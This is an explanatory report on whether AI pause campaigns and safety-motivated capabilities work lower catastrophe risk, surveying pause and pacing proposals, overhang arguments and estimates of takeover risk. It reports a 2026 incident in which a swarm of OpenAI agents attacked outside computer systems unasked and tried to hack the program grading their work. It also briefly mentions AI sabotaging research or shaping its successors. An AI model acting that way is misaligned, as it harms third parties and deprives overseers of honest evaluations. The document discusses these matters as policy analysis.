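# Whether Pause Campaigns and Capabilities-Related Work by the AI Safety Community Make AI Safer

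## What is being judged, and by what measure

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers whose stated aim is to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. By catastrophe they mostly mean human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Some campaign to pause AI development. Others work on AI in ways that also make it more capable, often inside the companies that build it. Critics, including some members of the community, think one or both activities have made a catastrophe more likely.

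The AI safety community has no membership list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, because its members share a set of worries. Many came to those worries through effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford University in the 2010s and tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the field began with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their worry into problems an engineer could work on, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Frazier counted people who develop AI among the community's likely members, so the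 people who warn about AI and the people who build it overlap.

Pause AI UK is an example of the campaigning. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that the group's first protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. In September 2026 it demonstrated outside Downing Street, after tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. It wants the government to stop technology firms from developing the next generation of AI. A pause in this sense is a halt to training more capable models, for a fixed or open-ended period. Pacing is a milder policy that limits how fast capabilities advance without necessarily halting them.

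The other activity is capabilities-adjacent work, which people do for safety reasons and which also makes AI more capable or helps a company that builds it. For example, a researcher who fears that future AI systems will ignore their instructions might invent a training method that makes models follow instructions more closely. This makes the models safer in one respect, and it also makes them better products. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies use such advances almost at once to ship products sooner and to build better tools for their own developers. It concludes that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer.

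### How AI advances

A model gets most of its abilities from a training run, a computation, often lasting weeks or months, that adjusts the model to fit very large amounts of data. The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a company uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of proposals to slow AI down, divides a company's compute among three uses: serving customers, capabilities research, and safety research. All three need the same chips, so a company that uses more compute for one has less for the others.

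Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by more than 100 experts, attributes recent advances to growing compute, better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets. A ban on large training runs would restrict only part of this, because people could still build data centres and develop better methods.

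A frontier company is one of the few whose models are at or near the most capable in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts in nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates the start of takeoff from a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. From then on, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan follows the group's estimate that takeoff would last a year and a half if nobody slows it down, but people in this dispute disagree about how long it would last.

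### Net safety value

The net safety value of an activity is the chance of catastrophe without the activity minus the chance with it. A positive value means that the activity made people safer. Nobody can measure the value directly, because only one of these two cases ever happens.

An invented example shows how good safety research can have a negative net safety value. Suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in five years, with a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Each year of preparation by everyone else lowers that chance by a fifth, so it would be 40 percent if the systems arrived in four years. A team now develops a method that cuts the chance by a tenth, whenever the systems arrive. If the arrival date stayed fixed, the method would lower the risk from 32 to 28.8 percent. But the method also makes AI more useful, which attracts investment, and dangerous systems arrive a year early.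 The chance of catastrophe is then 40 percent less a tenth, or 36 percent, so the research has raised total risk by four percentage points even though the method worked as intended.

| Case | Dangerous systems arrive in | Chance without the method's protection | Chance with it | Net safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team | 5 years | 32% | – | – |
| Team brings the date forward by a month | 4 years 11 months | 32.6% | 29.3% | +2.7 points |
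| Team brings the date forward by a year | 4 years | 40% | 36% | −4 points |

Whether the research reduces risk overall depends on how far it brings the date forward. If each year of preparation multiplies the risk by 0.8 and the method multiplies it by 0.9, the two effects cancel when 0.8 raised to the power of the years lost equals 0.9, which happens at about 0.47 years, or a little under six months. Two people who agree about how well the method works should therefore disagree about whether the research was worth doing if one thinks it saved the industry a month and the other thinks it saved a year.

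The comparison also has to include what other people would have done. If a rival laboratory would have published the same method three months later, the team is responsible only for making it available three months sooner, and deserves much less credit or blame. Much of the argument about safety researchers is about how soon somebody else would have done the same thing.

None of the numbers in the example has been measured. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and without that figure nobody can say how much risk a lost year adds. It may not even be clear whether a lost year raises or lowers risk. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates two sources of danger. The danger from having a model of a given capability in use builds up month by month, while the danger from training a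 stronger model with unknown properties builds up with each gain in capability. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new model, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous one. If all the danger comes from models already in use, at a steady rate for a given state of knowledge, and safety research does not speed up, then slowing down only adds exposure, and an extra month has negative value. That result depends on the paper's assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does. Most people who want a slowdown believe that the step to a stronger, untested model carries much of the risk, in which case extra months can be very valuable.

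### Three questions that people run together

The question "Are you for a pause?" contains at least three separate questions, though much of the public argument treats it as one. A person can answer them in almost any combination.

Whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely depends both on AI and on what people would do with the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the simplest argument that it would, which is that safety progress takes time, and people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage will not destroy them. This holds even if AI systems come to do most of the safety research. The best-known argument that it would not is that compute and better methods would build up during the pause, and this overhang could speed up AI development once the pause ended.

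Whether campaigning for a pause is a good idea also depends on politics. A campaign changes the odds of a pause, but it also affects other things, such as which weaker laws pass and which politicians come to dislike the whole subject. If a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and a campaign makes a pause one percentage point more likely, the campaign's direct benefit is a tenth of a percentage point. A fairly small side effect could outweigh that benefit or double it. Someone can therefore think a pause would be excellent and still think a particular campaign is harmful.

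In 2023, Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban frontier AI development outright, by force if necessary, but he refused to sign that year's open letter calling for a pause. The forum post *williamkiely's shortform* reproduces a book passage that links his refusal to his view that nothing short of a ban would save humanity. The passage treats the refusal as indirect support for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, though the two agreed on almost nothing else about the subject. Hassabis had objected that a moratorium would leave people at the mercy of "random actors".

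The question of whether to do capabilities-adjacent work for safety reasons arises with or without a pause. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out the disagreement. Some people hold that safety research needs access to the most capable models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. Critics call this argument an excuse for pursuing profit and status, and think that capabilities progress without matching safety progress leaves the world worse off.

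A person can consistently want AI development to slow down and defend working at a frontier AI company, as Holden Karnofsky does. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. In the July 2025 interview 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that ideally the world would move a lot slower on AI. He also defended working for a frontier company, arguing that most of its competitors don't want to slow down and would carry on without it. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the question.

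### Why people dispute even the sign

In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone in AI safety could be reasonably confident, perhaps 60 percent, that a project would help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tended to think they were "worse than 51/49". He expected the figure to move closer to "50+ε%", or barely above 50 percent, as people learned more about the considerations they had missed.

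His reasons included specific ways that even research that sounds benign, such as work on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers, could do harm. The method might draw people away from another approach that would have worked. It might work a little and convince everyone that the problem is solved. It might work very well and help a small group of people use obedient AI to seize power. A researcher might even do harm by annoying the wrong person.

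Karnofsky's remark was only about a single person choosing a single project, and about that project's effects on the whole future of humanity, over billions of years. He accepted that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for someone who hopes to affect something smaller. When Wiblin asked about doubling everything at once, Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51 to 49, because errors partly cancel in a large sample.

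How much the errors cancel depends on whether they are independent. If 10,000 equally important projects each independently had a 51 percent chance of helping, the chance that most of them helped would be about 98 percent. If they all relied on one assumption, adding more projects would barely improve the odds, because they would fail together. There is some reason to worry about this in AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the community has close networks and shared jargon, and saw a risk that its members would come to think alike.

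In June 2026, Elias Schmied, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Karnofsky's remark as the starting point for *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, which gives eight ways they could do harm. Several are about politics and institutions. Bad regulation could make things worse or raise the risk of conflict between great powers, activism could polarise people against the cause, and growth and professionalisation could erode the community's honesty. Misleading or weak research could create a false sense of security, which one commenter thought the most serious item. Safety work could also speed up capabilities, directly or through talent, funding and publicity. Schmied notes that the community contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

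The other three are stranger. Efforts to control AI systems could make them hostile. A takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and some safety work makes a human takeover relatively more likely. Future AI systems might also matter morally, in which case controlling them could wrong them. The last two mostly concern which outcomes are bad, so people could still disagree about them even if they agreed on the chance of each outcome. Net safety value measures only the chance of catastrophe, so it does not settle them. The rest of the list does bear on that chance, so narrowing the question to net safety value removes only some of the doubt.

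Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", with "very low credal resilience", meaning that a little new evidence or argument could change the number a lot. Schmied also disclaims having a properly considered view. The estimate is a hunch about the past record of a whole field, while Karnofsky's figure is a hunch about a single future project, so the two do not contradict each other.

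An activity that will probably reduce risk can still increase it on average. Suppose an activity has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by two. On average, it raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the possible harms of safety work are more than one and a half times as large as its possible benefits, even Schmied's 60 percent would be too low to justify it. If the harms are no larger than the benefits, Karnofsky's figure of just over 50 percent would be enough.

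### A test for clearly useful work

With this much doubt, it would help to find work that is good whichever side is right. Work counts as clearly useful here only if its net safety value is positive whether takeoff lasts a few months or many years, whether or not a pause happens, and whether progress after a pause is gradual or sudden. The size of the benefit can vary across these cases.

The invented training method fails this test because it is good if it brings dangerous systems forward by a month but bad if by a year. How much a lost year matters depends on what takeoff looks like and whether anyone will pause.

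Gan applies a similar standard to promises about AI regulation, counting a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. The test here also has to be limited to views that informed people hold, because any activity can look harmful under a sufficiently odd assumption. It requires much less than confidence about the next billion years, which Karnofsky thinks nobody should have. Work that fails the test may still be worth doing, but the person doing it then needs a reason to believe the particular assumptions about takeoff or pauses that make it good.

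## The case for campaigning for a pause

People who campaign for a pause argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. A company that stopped alone would fall behind competitors that carried on, so governments have to make them all stop or slow down. Governments are unlikely to do that unless people ask them to.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) hold a stark version of this view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found. They expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically important activity, with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to steer it. They think this would probably end in human extinction. People who are much less pessimistic can also want a slowdown.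 If the chance of extinction were 5 percent and an extra year would cut it to 4 percent, that year would still be worth a great deal.

Some people inside the industry support the claim that no company can stop alone. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

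If every company felt that way, each would stop once it had proof that the others had stopped. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead, which gives every company a strong reason to cheat. If some companies would cheat, somebody has to be able to punish them. Governments can do this within their own countries, but they need agreements with one another to do it across borders.

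### Stopping, and for how long

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that the laboratories followed them. Laboratories could keep making their existing systems more accurate and reliable. The signatories did not specify who would decide when training could resume.

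Yudkowsky thought six months far too short. In Time magazine a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a cap on the compute anyone could use to train a model, with governments lowering it as training methods improved.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has a clear condition for ending the ban, but it is vaguer about what companies would have to stop doing. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence,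 so a regulator would have to limit something measurable, such as compute.

Barnett and Scher's proposal has two parts. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. A Halt would use it to impose a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to go on. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed with the full text of a possible treaty that would limit the scale of AI training, and a plan for building up to the final agreement in stages.

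Barnett and Scher compared the Halt with three alternatives: a government that mostly leaves companies alone, an American national project to build advanced AI first, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rated the Halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and each alternative as high-risk for at least one of these. They gave the Halt a middling risk of locking in a bad political order. These ratings are their own judgments and assume that a Halt can be achieved. Barnett and Scher concede that it would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy.

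The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026, describes a long slowdown that begins with a short pause. *AI 2040* calls this policy Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the most dangerous stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

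*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China declare all their compute and pause new training runs. Each country checks that the other's data centres are doing only inference, which means running finished models for users. After long negotiations, training resumes, but every frontier company has to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Companies do not publish the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, because a secret project could use them to speed up its own research.

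The plan also includes a way to undo progress if the deal collapses. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, each country destroys its data centres abroad because it expects its rival to seize them otherwise.

All this depends on knowing where the chips are. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and checking a new one would add 0.1 to 1 percent to its cost.

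Plan A also considers a complete and lasting halt, which it calls Plan S. It is somewhat sympathetic to the idea, but expects that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years. If a halt ended in the same way, the race would resume, possibly between more hostile governments. A longer halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed. Plan A instead favors advancing slowly while a treaty is working.

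The choice depends partly on how long a treaty would last and partly on how useful more capable AI would be for safety research. People should prefer the halt if they expect the treaty to hold and think stronger AI would be too dangerous or unhelpful to use for that research. If they expect the treaty to fail, they should want to use the years before it does to make careful progress.

### Why company leaders changed their minds

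Hassabis opposed a pause in 2023. By 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, listed him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who would support managing the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that it had become necessary.

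One of Amodei's reasons was recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of it. Favaro and Clark had published some evidence from inside Anthropic in June. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. As a standard test, Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

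Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent five months earlier. But at moments when the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

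None of this directly measures how fast AI is improving overall. In August 2026, IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed an acceleration, but benchmarks from Epoch AI, an independent research group, did not. Newer evidence supports Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

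Amodei's other reason was an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. A swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

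He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is good evidence for the campaigners' claim that companies do not fully control the systems they already have. It is weaker evidence for a pause, because a company might fix such faults without pausing training.

Most of the leaders still do not support a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe. Leaders also have a commercial reason to like this approach, because if every company slows down together, none has to give up its position in the market.

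### Slowing down without stopping

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that governments and companies would need to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the letter attracted so much support because it separated preparing to slow down from doing so. It also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without agreeing with anyone else's estimate of the risk.

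Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter much too soft. It opens with the statement that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this is not guaranteed. Soares objected that experts are really arguing about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with the criticism but thought a blunter letter would have lost important signatories.

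IFP tried to turn the letter into a policy that people who doubt the danger could accept. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into safety research, protection for society, or getting existing AI into wider use. If no company crossed a threshold, none would have to slow down, and even if one did, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Setting the thresholds is the hard part, and IFP has not yet said where they should be.

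In August, the AI Futures Project published a more concrete set of options for the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to spend 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research.
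3. **A delay on using new models for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Under the second option, companies would keep 5 percent of their compute for making AI more capable. The group assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, so progress would continue as if a tenth of the industry's compute went to capabilities. Companies would have to publish their safety research because a regulator would struggle to tell it from capabilities research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors.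 However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it if the arrangement works.

The nine-month delay would matter most if AI systems were greatly speeding up research. If they contributed little, banning the newest ones would sacrifice little, so people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose a ban. The ban would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

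The group considers the limit on risk the best option if the government can run it well. It would reward companies for being safe, whereas the other rules reward them only for being slow. For example, a company could gain by choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much compute. But the limit would depend on assessors' judgments, which companies would try to influence and a malicious government could use to punish a company it disliked.

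The group supposes, for illustration, that a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It suggests that rules of this kind could lower the chance to about 40 percent by limiting each of three frontier companies to an average risk of about 1 percent a month, which would bring the total to 40 percent after about 17 months. If the rules also stretched takeoff to two and a half years, the monthly limit would have to be closer to 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40. The group stresses that it is highly uncertain about these numbers and acknowledges that 1 percent is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

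Amodei's September plan has three steps, though they could happen in a different order. First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

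His November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) summarises in the newsletter post *AI*. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block its release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also block companies from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This rule would amount to a pause for any company that could not show enough progress on safety.

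The speed limit works like the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay, but Amodei proposed a wait of only 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times attributed the difference between the proposed and adopted waits to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, the difference supports the campaigners' view that a company will do much less alone than it would if every company had to do it. Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is evidence that a company can still do something alone.

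In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. In an earlier post, he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He now thought 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

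In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Amodei's strategy assumes that competent engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A longer wait would not satisfy people who reject that assumption, because they want companies to stop until somebody finds a better method.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
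|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Large training runs anywhere | No set end |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | With scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Frontier development and deployment worldwide | When researchers can justify confidence in its safety |
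| Plan A | New training runs, then secrecy in AI research | Training resumes after negotiations; the slowdown lasts about a decade |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet | – |
| IFP's conditional version | Automated AI research above a risk threshold | When the research no longer exceeds the threshold |
| AI Futures Project's domestic options | Training, compute, research use of new models, or risk | Regulators adjust the limits over time |
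| Amodei's speed limit | Use of each new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days for each model |

### The value of being able to slow down later

Even someone who thinks it is too early to slow down AI development can want governments to be able to slow it down. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed the July letter without knowing whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Barnett and Scher similarly think their Off Switch should be uncontroversial even among people who would never vote to use it.

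The ability to pause takes time to build. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that its inputs have many other uses. Countries have checked each other's weapons before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but such arrangements took decades to develop. Governments would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

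Preparation could also make a slowdown less disruptive. AI Futures Project thinks that if China and the United States agreed to stop training tomorrow, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to prove compliance. If engineers had already worked out how to modify data centres to run only finished models, people could keep using AI during the pause. Early practice would also teach regulators how to enforce the rules and set a precedent for stricter ones.

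Waiting for clearer evidence is dangerous because by the time everyone agreed that AI had automated coding, AI systems might have passed more dangerous milestones. Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing would clearly be useful today, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. But they all want the government to start testing a moderate version now.

IFP also argues for preparing because the public will probably demand action if AI causes serious harm, and politicians without a good plan may choose a bad one. IFP's example is a ban on data centres, which would slow AI research but also reduce the compute available for protecting people. Its 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal body that studies AI risks, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. IFP chose measures that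 would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

An invented example shows how much preparation might matter. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that governments will want to slow AI down in the next few years, and that preparing would raise their chance of success from 10 to 50 percent. If a successful slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, preparing lowers it by 0.3 × 0.4 × 10, or 1.2 points on average. A campaign responsible for a tenth of the preparation would account for 0.12 points. That is slightly more than the direct benefit of the campaign in the earlier example, which made a pause one percentage point more likely.

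The calculation leaves out the risk that governments would misuse their new powers, for instance by slowing AI at the wrong time or by favouring particular companies. Because of this risk, IFP rules out measures that would create a regulator likely to be misused.

The argument supports some campaigns much better than others. The July letter directly asks for the tools that a later slowdown would need. A protest for an outright ban helps build those tools only if politicians respond by funding verification or training inspectors. If they instead pass a symbolic law or lose patience with the subject, the protest has not made a later slowdown easier.

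## The case that a pause would increase the danger

Some opponents of a pause worry about catastrophe as much as the campaigners do. They think a pause could delay progress for a few years and then let it happen all at once, or leave AI development to less careful people. Some also fear that governments would never end the pause.

### How progress could build up during a pause

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, which concludes that there are none, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical policy. Governments everywhere ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years, then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so once it ends companies can immediately train models with far more compute than before. Capabilities then rise extremely fast, perhaps in a single jump, until they return to their previous trend.

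A real pause would probably leave some AI research free as well, so better methods could build up alongside better chips:

1. Governments stop companies from training larger models.
2. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, and companies keep buying them.
3. Researchers keep finding better training methods by experimenting on small models.
4. The pause ends.
5. Companies combine the new chips with the new methods, and within months make gains that would otherwise have taken years.

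A hardware overhang is compute that builds up while rules restrict training, and that companies could use at once when the rules end. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better training methods that builds up in the same way. Their effects multiply, so if companies come out of a pause with ten times the compute and methods that get three times as much out of each chip, their next training run could be effectively thirty times as large.

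What builds up depends on what the pause leaves free:

| Restriction | Hardware overhang | Algorithmic overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Yes | Yes, if small experiments continue |
| The same cap, plus a halt to new chips and data centres | Little | Yes, if small experiments continue |
| Ban on all capabilities research, with chipmaking left free | Yes | Little, if governments can enforce the ban |

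The AI Futures Project's temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers, would also create a hardware overhang, because companies could turn their data centres back to training when the rule ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, create no overhang.

Better methods would accumulate even if research continued at its normal pace. People disagree about whether a cap on training would speed up the search for them. AI Impacts doubts it, because companies already have a strong incentive to find any better methods that are easy to find, and because some methods work or are worth using only at large scale. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* objected that frontier companies may be neglecting efficiency because they concentrate on getting any benefit at all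 from the most compute they can use, and that a cap would push them to work on efficiency.

A pause would cause a jump in capabilities only if companies were suddenly freed from the restriction and could catch up to where they would have been without it. A government could avoid a sudden release by raising its cap a little each year. But a law can expire on a fixed date, a court can strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress can repeal it.

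Suppose the largest training run normally triples in size every year, and a pause lasts three years. If companies catch up completely, the largest run grows 27-fold within months of the pause ending. If they don't catch up at all, it starts tripling again from its old size, and AI stays three years behind where it would have been. AI Impacts expects something in between. Companies learn from each run how to do a larger one, and AI products bring in the money and staff for the next run, so a pause would leave them without some of what they need to catch up.

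A jump would be dangerous because it would shorten the period when safety work is most useful, which is when researchers are close to building a very dangerous model. They then have better systems to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. A large stock of chips could also make a finished model more dangerous. Another reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. If so, the chips used to train the model could run about 1,250 copies of it.

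*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* treats overhang as a design problem. It proposes taxes that governments could adjust as evidence came in, so that AI would advance slowly through the capability levels where safety work helps most.

### Belrose's case against a pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in three ways. She was criticising the pause that governments were likely to adopt, which she expected to be much worse than the one campaigners wanted. Some of her premises are now out of date.

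Belrose expected a pause to damage alignment research, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She also expected governments to make safety researchers seek approval in case their work improved capabilities, which would slow them down further.

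Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked mostly on theory and, in her view, achieved very little. MIRI, a leading centre of that work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, could turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. RLHF also made the models better products, which Belrose took as a sign that holding back capabilities research always holds back alignment research too.

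She was optimistic about alignment partly because developers can inspect and change every number inside a model. Training adjusts all of those numbers to improve performance, so she expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not improve the model's score. One commenter replied that a model might learn to behave well only in situations like those in its training, and that researchers could not yet reliably tell such a model from a trustworthy one.

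Events in 2026 weakened this part of her case by making it hard to claim that people can align the strongest models pretty well. The OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' computers also tried to hack the program grading their work. Training does not automatically remove that kind of misbehaviour, because a successful hack would raise the agents' score. But the incident supports her point about feedback, since people learned about the problem from a system that already existed.

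A pause today would leave researchers with far better models to study than GPT-4. Current models write most of Anthropic's new code, and could help with the research too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks a slowdown should make room for this work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he proposes restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way for developers to earn permission to continue. Belrose's objection would still apply to a pause that lasted until researchers had learned most of what they could from current models.

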